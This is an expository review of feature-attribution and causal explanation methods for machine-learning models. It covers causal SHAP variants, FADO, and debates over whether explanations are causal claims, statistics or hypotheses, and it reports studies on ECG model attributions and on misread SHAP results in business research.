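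The asymmetric causal values give the same result here, but the two methods differ when features interact. Suppose a model takes two independent fair coins and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The average output is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when we know only one coin. When the output is 1, ordinary and causal Shapley values therefore give each coin 0.25. Heskes and colleagues note that adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 0.5. The first coin is then always considered first, when knowing it alone doesn't change the average output, so the second coin gets all the credit.

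DAG-SHAP reduces this jump but doesn't remove it. The graph has three arrows, one from the first coin to the second and one from each coin to the output. The arrow between the coins must come before the second coin's arrow to the output, which allows three orders. The second coin completes the pair in two of these orders and the first coin in one, so the second coin scores 1/3 and the first 1/6. Someone who adds a harmless but mistaken arrow between the coins will therefore report that the second coin mattered twice as much as the first, although neither the model nor the data has changed.

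Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on simulated data, census data on income and a dataset on young men's wages. For each graph, they built a benchmark by splitting every feature into copies with one outgoing arrow each, then computing asymmetric causal values for the copies. With neural networks as the models, DAG-SHAP's average error was 6.84 on the simulated data, compared with 19.80 for the next best method, and it also had the lowest error on the two real datasets. These tests show that DAG-SHAP computes the values it was designed to compute, but they can't reveal errors in the graph, because the benchmark uses the same graph and would be wrong in the same way. None of the experiments deliberately used an incorrect graph.

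Sun and colleagues say they aim to attribute a prediction, not to estimate causal effects. They imagine a person whose body mass index is 5 units higher and whose sleep is 2 hours shorter than a baseline. If each extra unit raises heart attack risk by 1 percentage point on average and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2, these effects add up to 9 points. The model's prediction for this person might rise by 11 points because the two factors reinforce each other, and an attribution has to divide all 11 between them. Someone deciding whether to sleep more instead needs to know how much more sleep would lower their risk if their body mass index stayed the same.

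### Learning the graph from data

Most people who use SHAP have no causal graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, infer one with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link whenever the two variables are independent given some set of others. Colliders leave a recognisable pattern of dependence, which fixes the direction of some arrows. Regressions along the arrows then estimate Wⱼ, the total effect of feature j on the outcome. Causal SHAP computes Shapley values much as Heskes and colleagues do, multiplies each by

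γⱼ = |Wⱼ| / Σ|Wₖ|

and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

In a simulated test, smoking and stress raised both the risk of lung cancer and the amount of coffee people drank, while coffee had no effect on cancer. The algorithm recovered this causal graph. An ordinary version of SHAP produced attribution scores of 3.24 for smoking, 0.36 for stress and 1.95 for coffee, while Causal SHAP produced 5.35, 0.26 and 0.

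A score of zero is right for coffee's effect on cancer, but perhaps not for its effect on the model's prediction. A perfect predictor would not use coffee, just as it would not use ad spending, but a fitted model may use it in place of smoking and stress. If this model did, the new scores hide its real dependence on coffee by moving the credit to smoking. Suppose a model predicts cancer from coffee alone, and smoking is the only feature with a path to cancer in the graph. The rescaling then assigns the whole prediction to smoking. A smoker who drinks no coffee gets a low prediction, and the explanation gives smoking as the reason, even though the model does not use smoking and smoking raises the risk of cancer.

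The tests on real data cannot detect this. Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model then predicted irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. On the usual measure of ranking accuracy, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and 0.6271 respectively, and the next best methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These gaps are far smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.02. A method can also score well on this test by ranking highly the features that help prediction, whether or not they are causes.

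Ng and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects the data. If one does, the algorithm can wrongly represent its influence as an arrow from a feature to the outcome. The thermometer reading would then be the only feature with a path to y, and its score after rescaling would again be x/2. For future work, they propose using an algorithm that allows for hidden variables and combining several possible graphs when the data fit more than one.

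### Estimating effects without explaining a model

FADO, the method of Flaxman and colleagues, does not examine a predictive model at all. It takes a table of data and estimates, for each feature,

τⱼ = (E[Y | do(Xⱼ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xⱼ = −1)]) / σ

where the features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. This is a claim about the world, and an engineer could not use it to find out which inputs a model relies on.

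To build FADO, they generated random causal systems, simulated a table of 512 rows from each, and calculated the true effects from the system's equations. They then trained a neural network to predict the effects from the table alone. Training used about 1.2 million such tables from eleven families of systems, some with hidden confounders.

Five small causal patterns, each in 50 random versions, illustrate the difference from SHAP. The table shows average values for the feature of interest.

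| Pattern | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Measured confounder: X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Mediator: X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the outcome: Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Collider: X₁ → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

SHAP gives almost the same score to a cause of the outcome, an effect of the outcome and a collider. In the mediator pattern, it gives X₁ a very low score because the model can predict the outcome from X₂ alone. Changing the removal rule does not help much, since Flaxman and colleagues found that three variants of SHAP, including the "interventional" one, largely agreed. FADO separates causes from non-causes in all five patterns, but its estimate for the direct cause is only half of the true effect. Flaxman and colleagues recommend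 FADO for ranking features but not for measuring effect sizes.

In larger simulations, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.79 to 0.98 for FADO, 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP, and 0.38 to 0.57 for double machine learning. Double machine learning treated each feature in turn as the cause and all the others as confounders, even mediators and colliders, so its result shows how the method performs when nobody chooses the controls.

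FADO doesn't need a graph from the user, but it relies instead on what it learned from the simulated systems it was trained on. Data can reveal the direction of causation when the noise is not normally distributed. If x causes y in a linear system, the part of y that x does not explain is independent of x. In the wrong direction, the part of x that y does not explain is uncorrelated with y but still depends on it. With normal noise, uncorrelated means independent, so this difference disappears. FADO's correlation with the truth accordingly fell from 0.98 to 0.79 in linear systems with normal noise, and it was 0.83 with hidden confounders.

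Flaxman and colleagues prove that when the data fit several causal stories equally well, the best possible network of this kind returns the average of the effects they imply, weighted by how common each story was in training. On FADO's scale, the effect of x in the table of three stories is 1.41 if x causes y and 0 otherwise. If all three stories were equally common, the network's estimate would approach 0.47 as the data grew, which is wrong under all three.

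The results on real data are mixed. In a marketing experiment with 42,613 customers, a company had randomly chosen who received an email and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome. FADO had handled this "effect of the outcome" pattern perfectly in simulation, but here it gave the column an effect of 1.03. SHAP also ranked the column first. FADO estimated the effect of the email at −0.01, while a method for estimating treatment effects estimated it at 0.03. Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment correlated with the trial results at 0.85, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for single treatments.

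In a laboratory device with coloured lights and sensors, where experiments had measured every true effect, FADO gave its highest score, 0.92, to a second sensor that has no influence on the outcome. The blue light, with a true effect of 1.70, received 0.66. Rerunning FADO on random resamples of the data can help identify such errors. When Flaxman and colleagues did this, the features whose estimates varied most, including the sensor, tended to have the largest errors. But the resulting 95% intervals are much too narrow. They contained the true effect 82% of the time in linear systems where the data determine the effects, and 39% of the time in those where the data do not.

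## Causal fact, statistic or hypothesis: what an explanation is evidence for

Flaxman and colleagues estimated effects without the predictive model. Most researchers who want to learn from a model still explain it, and they disagree about what the explanation is evidence for. Some hold that every explanation makes a causal claim, which can be true or false. Others regard explanations as statistics, like averages or p-values, or as estimates of associations in the world that need a margin of error. Still others would stop giving explanations to users and test the model's outputs instead.

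### Causal models as the ground truth

Explanation methods often disagree, and many researchers blame this on the lack of a correct explanation to compare them with. Karimi (2026), in the position paper *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that one does exist, and that the system's structural causal model determines it. The argument starts from six questions meant to cover everything people ask of an explanation.

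| Question | Subject | What a correct answer must match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What explains the distribution of the data? | Data | Observations |
| 2. What underlying factors generate the data? | Data | Observations |
| 3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs? | Model | Effects of interventions |
| 4. How do the model's internal mechanisms function? | Model | Effects of interventions |
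| 5. Why does the model make this decision for this input? | Decision | Counterfactuals |
| 6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Decision | Counterfactuals |

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Computing it means working out the noise terms from what did happen, changing the input, and running the equations again.

Karimi calls an answer accurate and complete if it is exactly what the true causal model implies, and then proves two theorems. The sufficiency theorem is that someone with full access to the true causal model can answer all six questions if there are no causal loops or unmeasured confounders. The necessity theorem is that any causal model that differs from the true one, in an equation or in the distribution of the noise terms, gives a wrong answer to at least one question. Karimi concludes that methods such as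 SHAP and LIME are approximate attempts to discover causes, and that researchers should judge them as such.

The necessity theorem assumes that, for any two different causal models, at least one of the six questions has different answers. The proof then takes one line. If M is the true model and M̂ is a different one, then some question Q has Q(M̂) ≠ Q(M), and since the correct answer is Q(M) by definition, Q(M̂) is wrong. The theorem therefore adds almost nothing to the assumption and the definition of a correct answer.

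Karimi defends the assumption by considering causal models that imply the same independencies among the variables. Such models can fit the same data but differ in the direction of at least one arrow, so an intervention can distinguish them. This is a good argument that observational data are not enough, but it doesn't cover models with the same arrows. Suppose y = x + u in one model and y = x + 2u in another, where u is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The models give the same results for every observation, intervention and counterfactual involving x and y. For example, if x = 1 and y = 3, both imply that y would have been 2 if x had been 0. If question 2 is read as asking for the equations and noise terms themselves, the assumption holds, but only because one of the six questions then asks for the entire causal model.

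Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers approximate but never have. The comparison is only partly apt. Researchers can define a classifier's error without mentioning the Bayes classifier, and then prove that the Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error. Karimi defines a good explanation as one that agrees with the true causal model, so the true causal model does best by definition. The definition can still serve as a target, and Karimi argues that tackling causal discovery openly is better than inventing more methods that nobody can rigorously check.

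It is also unclear whether one causal model can serve for all six questions. The theorems concern only the model that generated the data. Elsewhere Karimi uses the world's causal model for questions about bias in the environment, and the network's own causal model, whose variables are layers and outputs, for questions about the network's internals. These two models have different equations. The proof for question 3 includes a warning that confounding or reverse causation could distort the relationship between inputs and outputs. That is a danger for someone who has only records of patients and their outcomes, but not for someone who can run the network.

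One could repair the theorems by joining the two causal models, so that real quantities determine the input fields, the fields determine the layers, and the layers determine the output. This larger model would be enough to answer all six questions, but most of them need only part of it. For the lender that scores only postcodes, its model alone is enough to work out how typing in a higher income would affect the score, but not how a real rise in income would.

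Karimi is right that questions about a model's behaviour are causal, but for many of them developers already have the true causal model, and the remaining difficulty is its size. Karimi describes research on the internals of networks as exact causal discovery that produces billions of small parts, which someone then has to group into variables that people can understand. Causal discovery remains unsolved mainly for questions about the world and about what a person could do to change a decision. Karimi accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies.

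### Statistics of a function

Bordt and colleagues class SHAP and LIME as statistics of a function and ask separately whether such a statistic explains anything. They define a statistic as having an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and its relationship to that concept is clear. A model's error rate has an interpretation because a low error rate means that the model will probably classify a new case correctly. A counterfactual explanation also has one, as it formalises the question of what would have to change to get a different prediction.

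Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal concept, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. Mathematicians accept the standard definition of a computable function partly because several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent. One can also list the properties any definition should have and show that only one formula has them all, as the physicist Richard Cox did for degrees of belief and the rules of probability.

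Bordt and colleagues observe that feature attribution methods are all meant to show which features are important for a prediction, yet often give very different results for the same case. The methods therefore cannot all formalise the same concept.

This follows, but it doesn't show that each method lacks an interpretation. For the fire alarm with two detectors, necessity, sufficiency and contribution led to different answers, each with a precise meaning, so the divergence may only show that "important" is ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee also derived SHAP's scores from a list of properties. But their theorem doesn't determine how to treat unknown features, and that choice decided whether income, which the model didn't use, received a score of 0 or 0.4. Few users who ask what was important have a view on how to treat unknown features. The argument from divergence therefore works best against people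 who report an attribution without saying which question it answers.

Bordt and colleagues compare attributions with p-values to show how badly people can misread even a statistic with a clear interpretation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. People often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers test for 1,000 effects, of which 100 are real, and detect 80% of the real ones. With a threshold of 0.05, they get 80 true findings and about 45 false ones, so the null hypothesis is true for 36% of their significant results. If 500 of the effects had been real, this share would be 6%. Researchers cannot tell from a single p-value which situation they are in, because the proportion of real effects has to be known from outside the experiment.

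People who read an attribution as an effect in the world also leave out information that has to come from outside the attribution. The thermometer reading, for example, had the same Shapley value in all three causal stories, so that value alone can't show which story is true. The p-value has one advantage over attributions, since teachers can point to its correct interpretation.

Bordt and colleagues advise anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair to use a fairness measure that captures what they mean, if one exists, instead of inferring fairness from an explanation. They apply the same reasoning to readable models. Reading the pneumonia model shows how it would respond to a change in a patient's features, but not whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use, because that depends on who the patients are. They also doubt that benchmarks can show how to interpret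 an explanation, since statisticians did not learn when to use the mean and when to use the median by scoring both on a collection of distributions.

The main rival view is that a model's explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions. On this view, users could understand a model as they understand a colleague, by asking which factors mattered, and explanations could support broad goals such as trust and collaboration. Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial and doubt that a single statistic can capture a concept as broad as trust. The reasons people give are not always accurate either. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) notes that experts often make good decisions and rationalise them afterwards.

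The rival view does identify an advantage of human reasons over many statistics. A loan officer who says "your income is too low" implies that a similar applicant with a higher income might succeed, and the applicant can hold the bank to that. A SHAP score of −4 for income does not imply this, as the credit card examples showed. Counterfactual explanations do, so we can treat explanations as statistics without losing this advantage.

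### Inference about the world under conditions

One question Bordt and colleagues list is how genetic variants influence the risk of disease. A statistic of f can help answer it only if f has a known connection to the world. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) try to specify that connection.

In many scientific models, each part stands for something real. Newton's equation for two bodies that attract each other contains their masses and the distance between them. A simple statistical model can also work this way. In their main example, a linear model predicts a student's maths grade from the student's grade in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20:

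maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The slope measures how strongly the two grades are associated, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.91.

A neural network that uses all the students' recorded attributes predicts better. Its mean squared error is 8.9 instead of 16.0, so the typical error falls from about 4 points to about 3. But its individual weights have no such meaning, because whether a large weight raises or lowers the predicted grade depends on the other weights. The size of one weight also cannot measure a property of students, because multiplying the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights leading out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged (ReLU(10a)/10 = ReLU(a)).

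Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that units or groups of units stand for concepts, as some researchers hope. One unit in an image network responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Changing units that seem linked to a concept also usually does not affect the prediction as expected. Some training methods even discourage such links. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

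Freiesleben and colleagues argue that only the model as a whole represents something, and that what it represents depends on the error that training minimises. The ideal predictor m gives the average outcome among cases with the same features, E[Y | X], if that error is squared error, and the median if it is absolute error. A trained model f estimates m.

An explanation can then be evidence about the world if one could compute the answer from m and the distribution of the features. For the average maths grade among students with a Portuguese grade of a, this is possible:

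E[Y | X_p = a] = E[m(X) | X_p = a]

Averaging the predictions over students who actually have a given grade produces a conditional version of partial dependence. If f is close to m, the resulting curve is close to the true one. Like Chen and colleagues, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend conditional tools for learning about the data and accept marginal ones for auditing a model. They blame many disputes about explanation methods on a failure to separate these two aims.

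The answers describe only associations. They don't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades, and the model can help answer that only if something like the back-door condition holds.

Anyone can average the students' recorded maths grades directly, without a model. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to get the answer, but they see a use for one when the features are easy to collect and the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future.

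The estimate has two sources of error. The trained model differs from the ideal predictor, and the average covers a limited number of cases. To assess both, researchers can train the model k times on different samples, calculate the height of the curve each time, and form the interval

mean ± t · √[s² (1/k + n_test/n_train)]

where s² is the variance of the k results, t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of held-out and training cases. The second term in the round brackets is a correction by Nadeau and Bengio for the fact that the training samples overlap. With ten runs that each hold out 20% of the cases, it makes the interval 1.9 times as wide.

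The same approach works for permutation importance, using the rise in error after shuffling instead of the height of the curve. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package, applies the correction to these scores. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) also treats partial dependence, permutation importance and average absolute SHAP values as quantities that vary from one trained model to the next, and gives them intervals based on the t-distribution.

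In the example with grades, the interval is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between trained models, which an interval based on a single model would not include.

These intervals are valid for the world only if the training procedure is unbiased, meaning that its models would average out to the ideal predictor over many training sets. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a strong and untestable assumption. Procedures that favour simple models often violate it. In the simulated subscription business, this preference led the model to rely on advertising spending, which an ideal predictor would have ignored. If every retrained model did the same, the interval for advertising would be narrow and would not contain zero.

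According to *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), permutation importance estimates a property of the ideal predictor only if the cases created by shuffling could occur in the real data.

### Verification in place of explanation

The three positions so far all keep explanations but disagree about how to read them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would largely give up explanations in one setting, where developers explain an already trained complex model to win users' trust. The paper has nearly 50 authors, including Karimi and Haufe.

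They argue, in part, that people confuse claims about the model with claims about the world, and causation with correlation. They set out the combinations in a table, and the version below adds an example of each from cases discussed earlier.

| | Claim about the model | Claim about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationship in the model | Correctly identified: the eyeball on a scan produced the label "brain cancer" | Wrongly extended to reality: asthma lowers the risk score, so asthma protects patients |
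| Correlation in the model | Wrongly presented as causal: income has a conditional SHAP score of 0.4, so the lender's model uses income | Wrongly presented as an explanation of reality: income has a score of 0.4, so a higher income makes applicants repay |

Only the top left cell contains a correct claim. The table leaves out correct claims about the world, such as those based on a partial dependence curve for a feature that meets the back-door condition, or on the association between two school grades. The table is a good list of mistakes, but it does not show that all inference from models to the world is mistaken.

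Afroogh and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanation is self-defeating. Suppose we use a simpler model M₂ to explain a complex model M₁. If M₂ is complete and faithful, M₁ was not a black box, and the explanation was unnecessary. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, we need a third model M₃ to explain how M₂ relates to M₁, and perhaps a fourth.

Neither half of this argument is convincing. Discovering that a large network computes x₁ OR x₂ makes the network understandable, which was the purpose of explaining it. When M₂ is imperfect, users need to know how often and where it is wrong, which they can measure by running both models on the same cases. An explanation can also be completely right about one thing without covering the rest. For example, the claim "Typing in a higher income would not change this score" needs no third model to support it.

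Their alternative, verification, is better supported. They define it as systematic testing of a model's predictions by qualified experts against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claims about the model's internals. They distinguish trust, a psychological state, from reliance, which depends on consistent performance. Doctors have prescribed the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades based on clinical tests, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Explanations, by contrast, can increase people's reliance on a model even when it is wrong.

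The argument is even stronger for systems in which several AI agents call tools and one another in an order not fixed in advance. Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation produced afterwards cannot reliably show what happened in such systems, and they recommend keeping tamper-resistant records and enforcing rules while the system runs.

Yet the pneumonia model would have passed a check against real outcomes, because even a perfect forecast of deaths under existing care would have given patients with asthma low risk scores. This counts against Afroogh and colleagues' claim that a system that is accurate in every scenario needs no explanation in practice. The physicians recognised the danger because they could read a rule that mentioned asthma.

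Clinical trials of a drug such as acetaminophen test what happens when doctors give it to people, whereas checking a forecast tests what happens when hospitals carry on as before. A trial in which the score decided who was admitted could have revealed the problem, though patients would have been harmed in the process. Experts who compare predictions with established knowledge might also have caught it, if they had thought to look at patients with asthma. Afroogh and colleagues allow for such checks, since they want technical analysis of models to continue and their criticism does not cover models that are readable by design.

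### Whether a faithful explanation of a reliable model gives understanding

Scientists often treat an explanation as insight into nature once the model predicts well (reliability) and the explanation describes the model accurately (faithfulness). In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness are not enough. Scientists establish reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the causal, mechanistic or counterfactual structure of the phenomenon.

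The first of three cases is a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Image maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed what the maps showed. The markers differed because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer matched the diagnosis in this way, the networks lost about half their performance.

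In the second case, more testing does not help. Suppose the way a patient is positioned for an X-ray goes along with the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test. A network that recognises positioning and a network that recognises disease then make the same predictions on all the available data, so their validation results are identical. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but by assumption the available data include no such patient. Someone has to obtain such a case by altering an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way, and both options require knowledge of the disease or the hospital.

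The third case has no misleading feature. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every input, but only one reaches its outputs by steps like nature's. Faithful explanations of the two models describe different steps. A scientist with only one of the models cannot tell whether it is the one that works like nature, and any match between its explanation and nature is luck.

The third case shows less than it may seem to, because what it shows depends heavily on what "every input" covers. If it includes inputs that someone has set from outside, then the model also predicts the effects of interventions correctly, which is a large part of what Oh and Jin call structure. For example, from a model that matches a fire alarm for every setting of its detectors, including settings made by hand, we can learn which detectors matter but not how they are wired. If "every input" covers only inputs as they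 naturally occur, the model can predict perfectly and still be wrong about every intervention, as the thermometer example shows.

Oh and Jin also consider a reply in Karimi's spirit, that one could build known causal relationships into the model so that a faithful explanation has to reflect them. They accept that this works, but point out that the causal knowledge then comes from the modeller. The constraint is also only as detailed as the modeller made it. If it fixes which parts of the model feed into which, it still leaves open how each part works. This shows that a better explanation method cannot provide the missing causal knowledge, but it doesn't refute Karimi, who claims only that the true causal model would settle the question.

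Freiesleben and colleagues' position needs almost no change, because they claim associations, not structure. The two networks in the second case estimate the same average outcomes for the same X-rays, so a scientist who reports that positioning predicts the diagnosis is right, but would be wrong to call positioning a sign of disease. Bordt and colleagues object to the aim itself, since "understanding" is too broad for any statistic to capture. Verification does worst on the second case because it consists largely of checks against outcomes. Both networks pass all of these checks, although one would fail in the ward with fixed positioning.

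Scientists can still use explanations as hypotheses. Oh and Jin reject the strong reading of an explanation, that it shows how the phenomenon actually works. They argue that even the weak reading, that it shows how the phenomenon might work, needs outside support, such as an existing theory or a feasible experiment. Without that support, researchers can't tell a promising feature from an accident of the training data. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues, more optimistically, that approximate explanations can justify scientific insights when researchers state their limits and test them. The two views are compatible if testing includes experiments on the phenomenon as well as on the model.

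### Equally accurate models with different explanations

An explanation that changes when the model is retrained is doubtful evidence about nature. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, measured how much explanations change with retraining in models that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Using 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients, they trained ten networks to detect each of nine conditions, such as atrial fibrillation. The ten networks for a condition learned from the same data but started from different random points. Mean ranking accuracy, on the measure used for the pneumonia model, was above 0.95 for every condition.

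They then applied 12 attribution methods, including integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP, to recordings from 250 patients whose data were not used in training. Each method assigns a score to every moment of the recording. If two networks for the same condition rely on the same parts of a heartbeat, their scores should rise and fall together. Arends and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.52 between networks, though their averages for individual conditions range from 0.54 to 0.62, so the overall figure should probably be a little higher. Even for normal heart rhythm, where they expected only a few relevant segments, the correlation was 0.57.

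SmoothGrad, which averages the output's sensitivity over many slightly noisy copies of the recording, had the highest correlation between networks, at 0.82. Guided GradCAM, which combines sensitivities with activity in the network's last layers, had the lowest, at 0.29. But consistency does not prove that a method is right. When the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, most methods' scores lost all resemblance to the originals, while SmoothGrad's kept some, so part of its consistency may come from the shape of the heartbeat. SmoothGrad did still find parts of the signal that mattered to the networks. When the researchers disrupted the 30% of each recording that it scored highest, accuracy fell to about 0.50, the level of guessing, which was the largest drop for any method.

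The axiom of implementation invariance covers only networks that compute the same function. Networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions, so the variation in their explanations may not be the conflict with the axiom that Arends and colleagues see. Some of the variation may accurately reflect differences in how the networks work, and some may be error in the methods. The correlation of 0.52 does not distinguish between the two. It would help to disrupt the parts of a recording that matter to one network and check whether the other nine networks' performance drops equally.

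For Bordt and colleagues, this result is not paradoxical, because statistics of ten functions can differ, just as the averages of ten samples do. Karimi's account also allows it, provided each network has its own causal model. Ten different explanations can then each be true of its own network, but they cannot all describe the one causal model of the heart.

Freiesleben and colleagues' approach is to treat each network as a noisy estimate of the same ideal predictor and report the spread. Suppose each set of scores is the sum of a part common to all the networks and an independent part of its own. A correlation of 0.52 then means that the common part makes up 52% of the variance in one network's scores. In an average over ten networks, its share rises to

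0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48/10) ≈ 92%

so averaging produces a much more stable result. Stability does not remove a bias that all the networks share, and because every network learned from the same recordings, the spread leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of patients.

An average over networks can also fail to describe any of them. In the earlier example, the models are f = x₁ and g = x₂, and the two features are always equal. The slopes of the output are 1 and 0 for f, and 0 and 1 for g, so the average is ½ for each feature, although neither model uses both. Neighbouring moments of a heartbeat are closely related, so the networks may also have been able to predict equally well from many different moments. Sensitivities like SmoothGrad's depend on how a network responds to small changes that might not occur in a real heartbeat, so they are not among the conditional tools that Freiesleben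 and colleagues recommend for inference.

It also matters whether one averages the models or their explanations. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to +1 or −1, let the outcome be x₁, and suppose that two training runs produce x₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₁ − 0.3x₂. The mean absolute SHAP value of x₂ is 0.3 in both models, so averaging the two scores also gives 0.3. If we average the models first, x₂ cancels out and gets a score of 0, which is correct for a scientist studying the outcome, because the outcome does not depend on x₂. The advice in the title of *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* would therefore help the scientist here, but it would mislead an auditor if only one of the models is in use, because that model does respond to x₂.

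The ten networks for a condition do about equally well on the same test, so verification barely distinguishes them. Their different attributions still suggest that they may behave differently on patients unlike those in the test. Experts could use this disagreement to choose what to test next, by running all ten networks on unusual recordings and examining the recordings on which the predictions differ. They could do this without believing that any of the attributions is correct.

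Even a stable attribution can be too vague to test as a hypothesis about the heart. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T-wave, the part of the heartbeat in which the heart's main chambers recover electrically, could reflect the wave's height, its shape, or how long after the start of the beat it occurs. Researchers can learn which of these a network uses by changing them one at a time in a recording and comparing the outputs. They need studies of patients to learn whether the same property indicates disease.

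## What happens when explanations are taken as facts about the world

Many business studies present a model's explanation as a finding about customers or markets without testing it. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% of them drew conclusions about the data from an explanation of a model. The share was 16.1% (9 of 56) among studies in leading journals and 54% (68 of 125) among the rest.

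### Claims about customers and markets

Almost all the studies (97.8%) ranked features by strength, and 75.4% described the direction in which a feature pushes the prediction. Both can be accurate descriptions of a model. "Higher peer influence raises the predicted chance of downloading the app" is a claim about the model, and the mistake is to drop the word "predicted", which makes it a claim about the world. Some studies also gave advice. Wang and colleagues cite studies that used SHAP to identify the smartphone features customers prefer and the drivers of hotel guests' satisfaction. They also cite one that proposed machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary linear regression.

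The sign of a feature's mean SHAP value is largely a matter of chance when the explained cases and the background cases are random samples from the same data. The typical advice to choose features with a positive mean, because they supposedly have positive effects, is therefore wrong even about the model.

To find out how often claims about direction and strength would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. The outcome depended on a sum of plain, squared and interaction terms. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of squared terms and interactions, with three levels of each. For every dataset they trained several types of model, kept the best one, and calculated two scores:

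- Direction: change one feature of a case and leave the rest alone. The score is the share of such changes for which the feature's attribution and the true outcome move the same way. (Where the true change is negligible, the attribution should barely move.)
- Strength: rank the features by average absolute attribution, once for the trained model and once for the true equation. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists.

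Both scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but some datasets scored much lower. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5. With five features, a ranking scores 0.5 if it swaps the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. A researcher with a single real dataset has no true equation to compare with, so they cannot tell whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

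These simulations were favourable because everything that affected the outcome, apart from noise, was a feature in the dataset. No hidden cause could give a feature the wrong sign. In the simulated subscription business, by contrast, customers' unmeasured need for the product gave the discount the wrong sign. High average scores in these simulations are therefore no reason to expect high scores on real customers.

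The direction score can also be low for a reason that has nothing to do with the trained model. Suppose the model has learned the true equation y = x₁x₂ exactly, the features are independent, and their averages are μ₁ and μ₂. The marginal Shapley value of x₁ is

φ₁ = ½(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ + μ₂)

If μ₂ = 1 and a case has x₂ = −0.5, raising x₁ by 1 raises φ₁ by 0.25 but lowers the outcome by 0.5. The strength score cannot detect such problems because it applies the same attribution formula to the model and to the truth, so a perfect model scores 1 even if the formula does not measure what a manager means by importance.

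More accurate models scored better, and an extra 5 percentage points of accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But when Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, the feature rankings still differed. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Of the properties of the data, correlation between features lowered the scores most.

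Averaging SHAP scores over the ten models improved the direction score, and averaging LIME over repeated runs improved both of its scores, but the bad cases remained. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement among good models as a warning. They measured how strongly two kinds of agreement between the ten models went along with correct explanations across the datasets:

| Tool and type of agreement | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
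|---|---|---|
| SHAP, models' explanations agree | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP, models' predictions agree | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME, models' explanations agree | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME, models' predictions agree | 0.13 | 0.02 |

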